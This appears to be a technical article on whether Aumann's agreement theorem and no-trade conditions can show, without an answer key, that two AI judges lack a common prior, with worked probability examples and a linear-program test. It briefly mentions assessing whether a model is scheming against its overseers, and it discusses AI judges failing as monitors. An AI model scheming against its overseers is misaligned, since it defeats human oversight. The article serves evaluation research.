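# Can Aumann's agreement theorem test whether independent AI evaluators share a prior?

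## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI judge is an AI model that reads a piece of work, usually another model's, and reports a probability that some statement about it is true. Suppose two judges read the same answer from a coding agent, and the statement is "this answer is correct". One judge reports 0.9, the other reports 0.1, and nobody knows whether the answer is correct. Can the reports alone, from this question or from many like it, reveal that something is wrong with the judges? *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree about the probability of an event once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Can we then use disagreement as evidence that two judges started from different probabilities?

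Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call judges the dominant way of evaluating language models and point to hundreds of deployments in working products. MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools handle millions of messages a month, runs 21 judges to watch for unsafe replies and poor teaching. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that only 0.6% of their flags identified a real failure before the company redesigned them, and 49% did afterwards.

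The usual way to test an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. The method in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), for instance, uses human-labelled examples to decide when a judge is too uncertain to give a verdict. It guarantees, with high confidence, that the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays under a chosen limit. But labels cost money, and for some questions nobody can supply them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much evidence an experiment on one model provides about whether a later model is scheming (secretly working against its overseers). Human experts are likely to disagree about this.

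Without labels, most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections such as asking the same judge several times, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Repeated asking detects random variation but not consistent errors. Norman and colleagues found two judges in production use that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly (reliability above 0.95) but favoured the answer in a particular position by more than ten percentage points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges that were fairly consistent with themselves still disagreed with one another on a non-trivial share of items.

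So even a weak check that needs no true answers would be useful. The simplest comes from *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025). If two judges disagree about which tasks a third model completed correctly, they cannot both be 100% correct, whatever the tasks were. Corrada-Emmanuel is explicit that this check cannot identify the faulty judge, and that agreement doesn't prove the judges are correct, because both can make the same mistake.

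That argument works for yes-or-no verdicts but does not carry over directly to probabilities, because 0.9 and 0.1 do not contradict each other the way "correct" and "incorrect" do. A judge that reports 0.9 allows that the answer may be wrong, and if it reports 0.9 often enough, some of those answers should be wrong. To say when a difference between probabilities is a fault, we need an account of how a reasonable judge arrives at a probability.

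### Priors, posteriors and private information

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it receives the evidence at hand. Suppose half of the coding agent's past answers were correct. A judge given this record, but not yet shown the new answer, has a prior of 0.5 that the new answer is correct.

Now judge A runs a set of tests on the answer. Correct answers pass these tests 90% of the time, and wrong answers pass 10% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 50 are correct, and 45 of those pass. The other 50 are wrong, and 5 of those pass. So 45 of the 50 answers that pass are correct, and a judge that sees a pass should raise its probability that the answer is correct from 0.5 to 0.9. This new probability is its *posterior*, the result of updating the prior on evidence. After a fail, the same arithmetic gives a posterior of 0.1.

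*Bayes' rule* is the general form of this calculation. Write p for the prior probability that the statement is true, π₁ for the probability of seeing the evidence if the statement is true, and π₀ for the probability of seeing it if the statement is false. Then

posterior = p·π₁ / (p·π₁ + (1 − p)·π₀).

With p = 0.5, π₁ = 0.9 and π₀ = 0.1, this is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. A judge that started at p = 0.2 and saw the same pass would end at 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Two judges with identical evidence can therefore report different numbers because their priors differ. A test for a common prior is meant to isolate this source of disagreement.

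Agents have a *common prior* when each agent's posterior comes from updating the same probability distribution on that agent's own evidence. So the judges must agree on how often correct and incorrect answers pass each test, as well as on the starting figure of 0.5. If one judge trusts the tests and the other thinks they are worthless, they do not share a prior, even if both start at 0.5.

The other source of disagreement is *private information*, meaning evidence that one agent has and another lacks. Suppose judge B cannot run the tests but can check the answer against the documentation of the software the answer uses, and this check is as reliable as the tests. If the answer passes the tests and fails the documentation check, judge A reports 0.9 and judge B reports 0.1. These are the reports from the opening example, and here the judges share a prior and both reason correctly. Someone who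 saw both results would report 0.5, if the two checks go wrong independently.

### Calibration, and reports on many questions

A judge is *calibrated* if the statements for which it reports a probability of 0.7 are true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. In the example, judge A reports 0.9 on 50 of the 100 answers, and 45 of those 50 are correct, so it is calibrated at 0.9.

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still be of no use in telling good answers from bad. One that reported 0.5 for every one of the 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them are correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any model that always states its overall accuracy. A language model assigns probabilities internally to the words it might produce next, and it can also state a confidence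 in words ("I am 80% sure"). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that either can be well calibrated while the other is not. Here, *report* always means the probability that the judge states.

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2021) note in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)* that posteriors are, by definition, calibrated under the common prior: given that an agent's posterior is x, the probability that the statement is true is also x. Checking whether that probability matches the real world requires an *answer key*, which assigns true or false (or a chance of being true) to every question.

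An examiner without an answer key can see the *joint distribution of reports*, which is how often each combination of the judges' reports occurs over many questions. If judges A and B work through 100 answers as described, and their checks go wrong independently, the expected counts are these.

| | B reports 0.9 | B reports 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reports 0.9 | 41 | 9 |
| A reports 0.1 | 9 | 41 |

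(The 41 in the top left comes from 40.5 correct answers that pass both checks and 0.5 wrong answers that do so by luck.)

Whether two judges could share a prior depends on how their reports combine. Suppose two other judges also each report 0.9 on half of the answers and 0.1 on the other half, but whenever one reports 0.9, the other reports 0.1. If the first judge is calibrated, 45 of the 50 answers to which it gives 0.9 are correct. If the second judge is calibrated, only 5 of those 50 are correct. No answer key makes both judges calibrated, so no common prior could have produced this pattern, whatever private information the judges had. A joint distribution of reports is called *feasible* if some common prior and some private information could produce it. The table above is feasible and the always-opposite pattern is not, although each judge reports 0.9 and 0.1 equally often in both.

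This test is useful only with at least two judges. Arieli and colleagues explain that when a single judge's prior is known, the only requirement is that the judge's posteriors average out to that prior. If the examiner doesn't know the prior, any set of reports from one judge passes, because the prior could equal their average.

### What "independent" can mean

People who build panels of judges often want the judges to be independent, and the word covers at least three different things.

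Independence can be causal, meaning that neither judge's report influences the other's. This is easy to arrange by running each judge separately, but it guarantees little. MagicSchool's panels consist of repeated runs of a judge, and the system flags a reply only if every run fails it. The runs need not influence one another at all, yet in each one the same model answers the same sort of question about the same text.

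Independence can mean that the judges have different evidence, as when judge A has test results and judge B has documentation. Two judges that never communicate may still have the same evidence. If both run the same tests, they will report the same number every time, and the second report will add no information.

Or it can mean that the judges' errors are uncorrelated, so that one judge's mistake on a question does not make the other's more likely. Their reports should still be correlated. In the table, A and B give matching reports on 82 of 100 answers because both respond to whether the answer is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, remark that opinions are "typically (indeed, hopefully)" correlated with the truth, and therefore usually with each other. The more useful condition is independence given the truth, the usual assumption behind Condorcet's jury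 theorem, which is the classical argument that large juries outperform small ones. Judges A and B satisfy this condition. Each is on the wrong side for 10 answers in 100, and both are on the wrong side for only 1. If they shared one set of tests, they would be wrong together on all 10.

Different evidence does not guarantee uncorrelated errors either. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant on sunny days. The weather has no bearing on guilt, but it influences every juror in the same direction, so even among innocent defendants one juror's opinion helps predict another's. AI judges made by different companies can also have common influences, such as overlapping training data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine of its judges were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors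 were independent.

A common prior requires none of the three. A distribution can be feasible even if the judges have overlapping evidence or go wrong on the same questions. Two copies of one model that always give the same report pass the test easily. Testing for a common prior is therefore a poor way to find out whether a panel is independent, and an examiner who cares about correlated errors has to look for them another way.

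### Two candidate tests and the data they need

The first candidate test comes from Aumann's theorem. The judges learn each other's reports until the reports are common knowledge, and any difference that remains counts as proof that the judges are not Bayesian agents with a common prior. *Common knowledge* is a demanding condition because it requires that both judges know the reports, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows that, and so on without end.

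The second test uses the no-trade condition that Arieli and colleagues describe. It takes two judges' reports on many questions and looks for a trading rule that would earn an outsider a profit on average, whatever the true answers were. The outsider buys from and sells to the judges at prices equal to their reports. Such a rule exists exactly when the joint distribution of the reports is infeasible.

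The data determine which of these an examiner can attempt. If each judge gives one report on one question, as in the opening example, the examiner has only two numbers. The examiner can't infer from them a joint distribution or what either judge knows about the other's report.

Reports on many questions give an estimate of the joint distribution, the input to the no-trade test. Anyone who runs two judges over the same stream of work can collect these reports, as long as the system stores the judges' probabilities and not only "pass" or "fail".

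Aumann's theorem applies to reports that the judges make after hearing each other. In the earlier case, A reports 0.9 and B reports 0.1. If A hears B's number and knows that B reports 0.1 only when the documentation check fails, A can work out what B saw and move to 0.5. B can do the same with A's number, so one exchange is enough to remove the disagreement. If the judges stayed at 0.9 and 0.1 after the exchange, that would be informative in a way that their first reports were not, but only if each judge understood how the other reached its number.

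An examiner who wants to try both tests has to collect the separate reports first. Once A has heard from B, A's report reflects B's evidence as well as its own, and the examiner can no longer recover from it what A would have reported alone.

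## Aumann's theorem and why one disagreement refutes nothing

Aumann's theorem depends on what two agents know about the question and about each other. To state it exactly and see when it applies to AI judges, we need a way to write down both kinds of knowledge.

### States, cells and common knowledge

A *state* is one way things might be, described in as much detail as the question needs, and an *event* is a set of states. Aumann describes an agent's evidence with a *partition*, which puts every state in exactly one group, called a *cell*. The agent learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more. It knows an event if every state in that cell belongs to the event.

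Take nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and a statement that is true in states 3 and 4. The agents have these cells:

- A: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}
- B: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}

Suppose the true state is 1. A learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3. The statement is true in one of these three states, so A's posterior is 1/3. B learns that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The statement is true in two of these four, so B's posterior is 1/2. A and B disagree, although they share a prior and have both updated correctly.

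They even know each other's posteriors. A knows that B's cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}, because it contains all three states A considers possible. B can't tell whether A's cell is {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, but A's posterior is 1/3 either way. The posteriors are still not common knowledge, because B does not know that A knows B's posterior. B considers state 4 possible, and in that state A's cell would be {4, 5, 6} and A would not know whether B's posterior was 1/2 or 0.

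A fact is *mutual knowledge* when everyone in a group knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class where every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. If one student tells the whole class, it becomes common knowledge.

Common knowledge involves infinitely many levels, but we can use the cells to check it in finitely many steps. We start with A's cell containing the true state, add every B cell that overlaps it, then add every A cell that overlaps the enlarged set, and continue alternating until the set stops growing. The result, M, consists of whole cells of A and also of whole cells of B, and an event is common knowledge exactly when it contains all of M. In the example, the set grows from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 3, 4}, then to the first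 six states, then eight, then all nine. "B's posterior is 1/2" is false in states 5 to 9, so it is not common knowledge.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose A and B have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that A's posterior for an event E is a and B's is b. The theorem says that a = b. To prove it, note first that A's posterior is a in every state of M. Since M consists of whole cells of A, we can list them as C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ, and in each one

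P(E and Cᵢ) = a · P(Cᵢ).

Adding these equations over all the cells gives P(E and M) = a · P(M), so a = P(E | M), the probability of E given M. B's cells divide M differently, but the same addition gives b = P(E | M), so a = b.

Aumann remarked that the result is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. The proof needs a common prior so that both sums use the same P, and common knowledge so that both run over the same set M. Without common knowledge, the sets can differ. In the nine-state example, A's 1/3 is the probability of the statement given states 1 to 6, where A always reports 1/3. B's 1/2 is the probability of the statement given states 1 to 4. The two probabilities can differ because they are conditioned on different sets of states.

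### Judges that do not communicate

Aumann's theorem requires the judges' posteriors to be common knowledge. Two judges that run separately normally don't meet this condition, because neither has received the other's report. When developers isolate judges so that they can't influence each other, they also prevent the theorem from applying.

Such judges can be far apart and still share a prior. The tests and the documentation check already gave one way to arrive at 0.9 and 0.1. There is another way, which extends to almost any pair of reports. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the judges answer 90 questions.

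| A reports | B reports | Questions | Statement true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 40 | 0 |

The three pairs have chances 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. A reports 0.9 on 50 questions, and the statement is true in 45 of them. B reports 0.1 on 50 questions, and the statement is true in 5 of them. Each report is the correct posterior for a judge that learns only which of its two reports applies. A and B disagree by 0.8 on the 10 questions in the middle row.

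In general, suppose A reports x and B reports a smaller number y. Choose any t between x and y as the chance that the statement is true when this pair occurs. For each question with this pair, add (x − t)/(1 − x) questions on which A still reports x but B knows that the statement is true, and (t − y)/y questions on which B still reports y but A knows that it is false. Both judges' reports are then correct posteriors. With x = 0.9, y = 0.1 and t = 0.5, both fractions equal 4, which gives the table.

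If x is 1, t must be 1 and the first group of extra questions is unnecessary. If y is 0, t must be 0 and the second group is unnecessary. These requirements conflict only when x is 1 and y is 0, because the statement would then have to be both certainly true and certainly false. So the only pair of reports that a common prior rules out is a certain yes and a certain no. Even then, the examiner should check that the reports were not rounded from values such as 0.997 and 0.003.

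Knowing the prior doesn't help the examiner. Adding 135 questions on which both judges know the statement is false lowers the prior in the table from 0.5 to 0.2, because the statement is then true in 45 of 225 questions. The pair (0.9, 0.1) still occurs. A common prior limits how often two judges can disagree this sharply, but the examiner can't estimate that frequency from one pair of reports.

### Letting the judges exchange reports

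The obvious remedy is to let the judges hear each other. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied two agents who take turns announcing their posteriors, each updating on the other's latest announcement. If the agents share a prior and their information partitions have finitely many cells, they always reach agreement after finitely many announcements.

Go back to the nine states, with state 1 true, and let A speak first.

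| Announcement | States it newly rules out for everyone | A still considers possible | B still considers possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A: 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B: 1/3 | none | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

A's first announcement rules out states 7, 8 and 9, in which A would have reported 0. B had already ruled these out, so B's posterior stays at 1/2. B's announcement rules out 5 and 6, which A had already ruled out, so A repeats 1/3. This time B learns something from A's report. In state 4, A would have started with {4, 5, 6}, and B's announcement would have left only 4, so A would now report 1. Since A doesn't, B rules out state 4 and moves to 1/3. At that point {1, 2, 3} is a whole cell for both agents, and the theorem applies.

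After the first two announcements, the agents had publicly stated different posteriors, which did not contradict the theorem. Once an agent announces its posterior, it is common knowledge what that posterior was at the time. The theorem concerns the agents' current posteriors, which reflect everything said so far. These become common knowledge only when further announcements would not rule out any more possibilities.

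Agreement doesn't guarantee that the agents have pooled their evidence. Suppose A sees the result of one fair coin flip, B sees the result of another, and each reports the probability that the coins match. Each agent reports 1/2 whatever it sees, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although together they have enough evidence to settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their process takes the agents in one step to the posterior they would have reached by sharing evidence directly. If both coins are slightly biased, each agent's report depends on which side it sees, so the other agent can infer that side from the report.

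*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that almost any transcript, meaning a finite list of alternating reports, could be the start of an exchange between Bayesian agents with a common prior. The only exception is that if one agent reports exactly 0 or 1, the other must immediately agree. Outside that case, continued disagreement doesn't rule out a common prior, however long an examiner waits. In one of the paper's examples, one agent keeps reporting 3/4 while the other reports 1/4 twice and then suddenly moves to 3/4.

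They construct such exchanges backwards, starting from a situation in which both agents agree on the last number. To insert an earlier report, they add states in which the listener would know the answer for certain. They choose the probabilities of these states so that the speaker reports the required number whatever its evidence, which means the report gives the listener no information. The listener then replies with a number other than 0 or 1, which rules out all the added states and returns both agents to the situation already constructed.

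Two judges could repeat 0.9 and 0.1 to each other for a hundred rounds, and some common prior and some private information would still account for the transcript. That explanation can require a very elaborate pattern of evidence, and it might be absurd for the judges at hand. An examiner who knows what evidence each judge could have received may be able to reject it, but the transcript alone can't rule out a common prior.

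### When the reports are nearly common knowledge

Real conversations fall short of common knowledge, but Aumann's theorem still holds approximately when the gap is small. An agent *p-believes* an event if it gives the event a probability of at least p. Agents have *common p-belief* in an event E if some event Z has occurred such that, whenever Z occurs, both agents p-believe Z and both p-believe E. Monderer and Samet used this idea to extend Aumann's theorem, and Neeman refined their result. As Pacuit and Yang (2025) state it in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, the result is that if two agents share a prior and have common p-belief in what their posteriors are, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

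The proof is an approximate version of the earlier averaging argument. Let q be the probability of the statement given Z. A has the same posterior a in every state where A p-believes Z, so a is the probability of the statement given that set of states. Z makes up at least a share p of that set's probability. The statement could be always false or always true in the remainder, so a lies between pq and pq + 1 − p. B's posterior lies in the same interval, so the two posteriors differ by at most its width, 1 − p.

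If p = 0.95, the posteriors can differ by at most 0.05. Reports of 0.9 and 0.1 are compatible with a common prior only if p is 0.2 or lower.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, use two numbers to measure how far the agents are from common knowledge on some event B. The number δ measures how imprecisely the agents can recognise B. For each agent there must be an event that it can recognise exactly, and the states in one of the two events but not the other must have a total probability of at most δ times the probability of B. The number ε limits the share of B in which the supposed common knowledge is false. If 3δ + 2ε ≤ 1, the posteriors differ by at most

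(2δ + ε)/(1 + δ),

which is never more than 2(δ + ε). With δ and ε both at 0.05, the bound is about 0.14. It never exceeds 0.5 anywhere in the permitted range, so whenever this theorem applies, it excludes 0.9 against 0.1.

The same theorem covers agents who know only a range for each other's posteriors. If it is common knowledge that A's posterior lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and B's between 0.1 and 0.3, they cannot share a prior, because under a common prior the ranges must overlap. The range version could be useful for judges that output "likely" or "unlikely", if everyone understands which range each word covers.

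Pawlowitsch and colleagues also allow for noise in the messages. If two agents exchange posteriors indefinitely and the noise in each message has a variance of at most ε, the expected squared difference between their final posteriors is at most 2√(εV), where V is the variance of the quantity they are estimating. For a statement with a prior of 0.5, V is 0.25. Noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point then gives a bound of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical difference of up to ten percentage points. The bound therefore doesn't rule out disagreements much larger than the errors in communication.

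To use these results on imperfect conversations, an examiner would need a way to measure p, or δ and ε. These numbers depend on how the judges' evidence is related, including what each judge would have reported in states that did not occur, and a transcript of one conversation does not contain that information.

### What else the agents must know about each other

Even if two judges reached full common knowledge of their reports and still disagreed, this would not prove that their priors differ, as Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. Aumann's framework also assumes common knowledge of four other things: which prior the agents share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it, and that agents update only on true information. For each of these, Lederman constructs agents who satisfy the requirement in the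 actual state but lack common knowledge that they do, and who disagree even though their reports are common knowledge.

Aumann's theorem requires the agents' shared prior to be common knowledge. Without that, agents with the same prior can disagree even when their reports are common knowledge. Suppose there are six states, and the statement being judged is true in the even-numbered ones. An agent called Evens learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the true state, and always reports a probability of 1/2. Another agent, Odds, learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. If Odds always thought all six states equally likely, it would report 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second, and Evens could tell the cases apart from that report. But in states 4, 5 and 6 Odds has a different prior, under which state 5 is four times as likely as any other state, so it reports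 1/3 there too. If the true state is 1, both agents have the same prior, with equal chances for all six states, yet it is common knowledge that Evens reports 1/2 and Odds reports 1/3.

Agents who know that they share a prior can still disagree. In another of Lederman's examples, it is common knowledge that the agents share a prior but not which prior it is, and their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/2. Two copies of one language model could be in a similar position. An examiner can tell each that the other is a copy, but neither can write down the prior they supposedly share. For a small exercise the examiner can supply one, for instance by telling both models that half of the answers are correct and that the tests are wrong 10% of the time. Both models must then adopt those figures, and each must know that the other has done so.

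Common knowledge of Bayesian updating is harder to arrange. Lederman describes an agent, Diotima, who updates correctly on the evidence she receives but would have updated wrongly on other evidence. She would report 1/2 either way, so her partner Arnheim learns nothing from her report and stays at 1/3. Telling the models to use Bayes' rule doesn't solve this, because each would also have to know that the other would follow the instruction whatever evidence it received. Handing the arithmetic to a calculator that both models know about would come closer.

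The requirement that agents know what they know can fail when evidence is blurry. For example, Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences below 0.6 centimetres. The sizes she can rule out depend on the true size, so the sets of sizes she considers possible overlap and don't form a partition. The sum in the proof must count every state exactly once, but here it counts some several times. Whichever rectangle appears, Clarisse assigns probability 1/2 to its being one of the extreme sizes. Walter, who knows the set-up but has not looked, assigns 5/8.

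Geanakoplos (1989) proved that some overlap is harmless. Agents still cannot agree to disagree if they never rule out the true state and their errors are "balanced". Roughly, this means we can weight the overlapping sets so that every state counts once. Two models could meet the stricter requirement if their evidence consisted of short, definite records, such as "the tests passed". A judge that forms an impression of 2,000 lines of code is in a position closer to Clarisse's.

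False information is probably the most familiar obstacle. Lederman considers an agent that is certain a statement is true, and would be certain even if it were false, and a second agent that is unsure. If the statement is true, neither agent believes anything false, but the second will not become certain because it thinks the first might be mistaken. A judge that suspects another of misreading a file or inventing a test result has the same reason not to change its view. An examiner could restrict the evidence to tool outputs that both judges can trust, but each judge would also need to know that the other reads them correctly.

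A conversation between models could therefore nearly meet all four requirements if the examiner states the prior, supplies short and accurate evidence, and has a calculator do the updating. But an examiner who does this can also compute the correct posterior directly and compare each judge's report with it to find out which judge was wrong, while the theorem can show only that something was wrong.

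## The no-trade condition: which patterns of reports a common prior allows

An examiner who keeps the judges apart must rely on the reports each makes on its own. The mathematics for this case comes from economic research on when people with different information would agree to bet or trade with one another.

### Bets that every agent accepts

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, studied traders who dislike risk and whose goods are already distributed so that, by their prior beliefs, no exchange would benefit one without harming another. Milgrom and Stokey proved that these traders will never agree to a trade, even after each receives private information that changes what the goods seem to be worth.

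Suppose A and B are considering a simple bet and care only about their average winnings. Let f be the amount that B pays A in each state, with a negative amount meaning that A pays B. If A expects to gain in each of its cells, the average of f under A's prior is positive. If B also expects to gain in each of its cells, the average of f under B's prior is negative. The same prior can't give f both a positive and a negative average, so agents with a common prior never face a bet from which both always expect to gain.

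A test also needs the converse, that such a bet exists whenever the agents have no common prior. This is true when there are finitely many states. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, published a proof from his 1991 doctoral thesis. Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, reached the result independently, and Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, found a short geometric proof.

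Samet treats each probability distribution over the states as a point in space, with one coordinate per state. An agent's posterior in each cell is one such point. Any prior that could have led to these posteriors is a weighted average of them, where the weights are the prior probabilities of the cells. The agent's possible priors therefore fill the whole region spanned by its posteriors. Two agents have a common prior exactly when their regions overlap. If the regions don't overlap, a flat surface separates them, which means that there are numbers f(ω), one for each state ω, with

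Σ p(ω)·f(ω) > 0 > Σ q(ω)·f(ω)

for every possible prior p of A and every possible prior q of B. These numbers are the bet. Each posterior is itself one of the points in its agent's region, so the inequality also holds for posteriors, and both agents expect to gain whatever they have learned.

Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, give an example with four states.

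| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's posterior after learning {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A's posterior after learning {3, 4} | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B's posterior after learning {1, 4} | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B's posterior after learning {2, 3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount B pays A | 2 | −1 | 4 | −3 |

A's posteriors require a prior in which states 1 and 2 are equally likely and states 3 and 4 are equally likely. B's require that 1 and 4 are equally likely and that 3 has probability zero. A prior that met both requirements would give all four states probability zero, which is impossible. In the bet on the last line, A expects to win 0.5 whichever cell it learns. B expects to win 0.5 after learning {1, 4} and 1 after learning {2, 3}.

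If B instead gave states 2 and 3 equal chances after learning {2, 3}, a common prior would exist, with probability 1/4 for each state. If B gave them 0.51 and 0.49, no common prior would exist. Hellman and Samet, in *How Common Are Common Priors?*, show that this fragility is typical. They fix what each agent can learn, so that no set smaller than the full set of states can become common knowledge, and let the posteriors vary. If splitting any cell further would create such a smaller set, every choice of posteriors has a common prior. Otherwise almost none does, and any choice that has one is arbitrarily close to others that don't.

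"A common prior exists" means only that some shared prior would have produced these posteriors. Hellman and Pintér give an example with two agents and five states, in which one agent learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. Its posteriors are the same whether its prior gave each state 1/5 or gave 1/6 to each of the first three and 1/4 to each of the last two, so no bet could distinguish these priors.

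Samet's version also has a loophole, because a common prior can give probability zero to states where the agents disagree. Suppose both agents always learn whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. They agree completely about the first pair, but in the second pair A gives each state 1/2 and B is certain of state 3. They still have a common prior, which matches their beliefs about the first pair and gives the second pair probability zero. Morris's version closes the loophole by requiring the prior to give positive probability to every cell of every agent. Because this requirement is stricter, more bets count as evidence against such a prior, namely those in which no agent ever expects to lose and at least one sometimes expects to gain. The loophole doesn't affect an examiner who sees how often each combination of reports occurs, since a combination that occurs on a tenth of the questions can't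 have probability zero.

A finite table of reports avoids the difficulties that arise with infinitely many states. Feinberg needed an extra condition, compactness, and gave an example where the equivalence fails without it. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) extends Morris's version to infinite models, but the condition that replaces a common prior there need not correspond to any probability distribution.

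To apply these theorems to AI judges, an examiner needs a lot of information. A state has to describe each judge's evidence as well as the answer to the question. The examiner would therefore need to know, for example, how likely judge A would think it is that B saw a failed documentation check, given each piece of evidence A might have, and the same for B about A. Asking the judges what they believe about each other on a single question would not be enough. Lipman (2003) showed that, in finite models, any finite number of levels of beliefs about beliefs at a single state reveals almost nothing about whether the agents have a common prior. These beliefs can only reveal that the agents disagree about which states are possible.

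### From reports to an answer key

So the examiner has only the joint distribution of reports, and must determine whether the judges' unseen evidence and beliefs could be filled in so that a common prior exists. The examiner can search over answer keys instead of the infinitely many possible kinds of evidence, because a joint distribution of reports is feasible exactly when some answer key would make every judge calibrated. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, list this among several equivalent conditions for two judges and note that it extends to any number.

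To see why, suppose first that a common prior and some private information produced the reports. For each combination of reports, take the probability under that prior that the statement is true given those reports. These probabilities form an answer key. Every judge is calibrated against it, because posteriors are always calibrated under the prior they come from.

Now suppose an answer key makes every judge calibrated. To construct a common prior, we draw a combination of reports at random, with the frequencies in the table, and make the statement true with the probability that the answer key gives for that combination. We then tell each judge only its own number. Because the judges are calibrated, the statement is true in 70% of the cases in which a judge receives 0.7, so that judge's posterior is 0.7. All the judges use this same distribution as their prior, and their posteriors have exactly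 the joint distribution in the table.

The search for an answer key is a *linear program*, a problem in which the unknowns have to satisfy linear equations and inequalities. For each combination of reports c, let N(c) be the number of questions on which it occurs, and let φ(c) be the unknown chance that the statement is true on those questions. For judge i and a value v, let Nᵢ(v) be the number of questions on which judge i reports v. The requirements are

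0 ≤ φ(c) ≤ 1 for every combination c, and

Σ N(c)·φ(c) = v·Nᵢ(v) for every judge i and every value v,

where the sum covers the combinations in which judge i reports v. The left side of the equation is the number of true statements that the answer key assigns to those questions, and the right side is the number that calibration demands. Standard software can find a solution or establish that none exists.

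The solution is usually not unique. In the earlier table, two judges both report 0.9 on 41 questions, both report 0.1 on another 41, and split on 18, with each judge giving the higher report on 9. Both judges are calibrated if the answer key marks as correct all of the first 41 answers, 1 of the second 41, and 4 from each group of 9. They are also calibrated if it marks as correct 40 of the first 41, none of the second 41, and 5 from each group of 9. The reports give the examiner no reason to prefer either key.

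### The inequality for two judges

With two judges, a family of inequalities can replace the linear program. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found these inequalities in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* (1995) while studying which formulas for merging several experts' probabilities are logically consistent. They call feasible distributions "coherent".

Let S be any set of values that judge A might report, and T any set of values that judge B might report. Add up A's reports over all the questions on which its report is in S, and write a(S) for the total. Define b(T) in the same way for B. Let N(S, not T) be the number of questions on which A's report is in S and B's is not in T, and N(not S, T) the number on which the reverse holds. The distribution is feasible exactly when

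N(S, not T) ≥ a(S) − b(T) ≥ −N(not S, T)

for every choice of S and T.

*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that every feasible distribution satisfies the inequality. If both judges are calibrated, a(S) is the number of true statements among the questions where A's report is in S, and b(T) is the number among the questions where B's report is in T. a(S) can exceed b(T) by at most the number of true statements in the first group but not the second, and there are only N(S, not T) such questions. Swapping the judges gives the other half of the inequality.

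The always-opposite judges fail this condition. If S contains only 0.9 and T only 0.1, then on 100 questions a(S) is 45 and b(T) is 5. The condition therefore requires at least 40 questions on which A reports 0.9 and B does not report 0.1, but there are none.

Arieli and colleagues read the inequality as a quantitative version of Aumann's theorem. If A's report is in S on exactly the questions where B's is in T, both outer terms are zero and a(S) must equal b(T), so the judges' average reports on those questions are the same. When the two groups of questions differ slightly, the averages may differ slightly. Suppose A reports x on m questions, B reports y on m questions, and k of A's questions are not among B's. The inequality then gives

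x − y ≤ k/m.

Reports of 0.9 and 0.1 are therefore possible only if k/m is at least 0.8, so B reports 0.1 on at most a fifth of the questions where A reports 0.9. This limit resembles the bound of 1 − p for agents with common p-belief, although Arieli and colleagues know of no formal connection between the two results. An examiner can read the counts k and m off the table, but not p.

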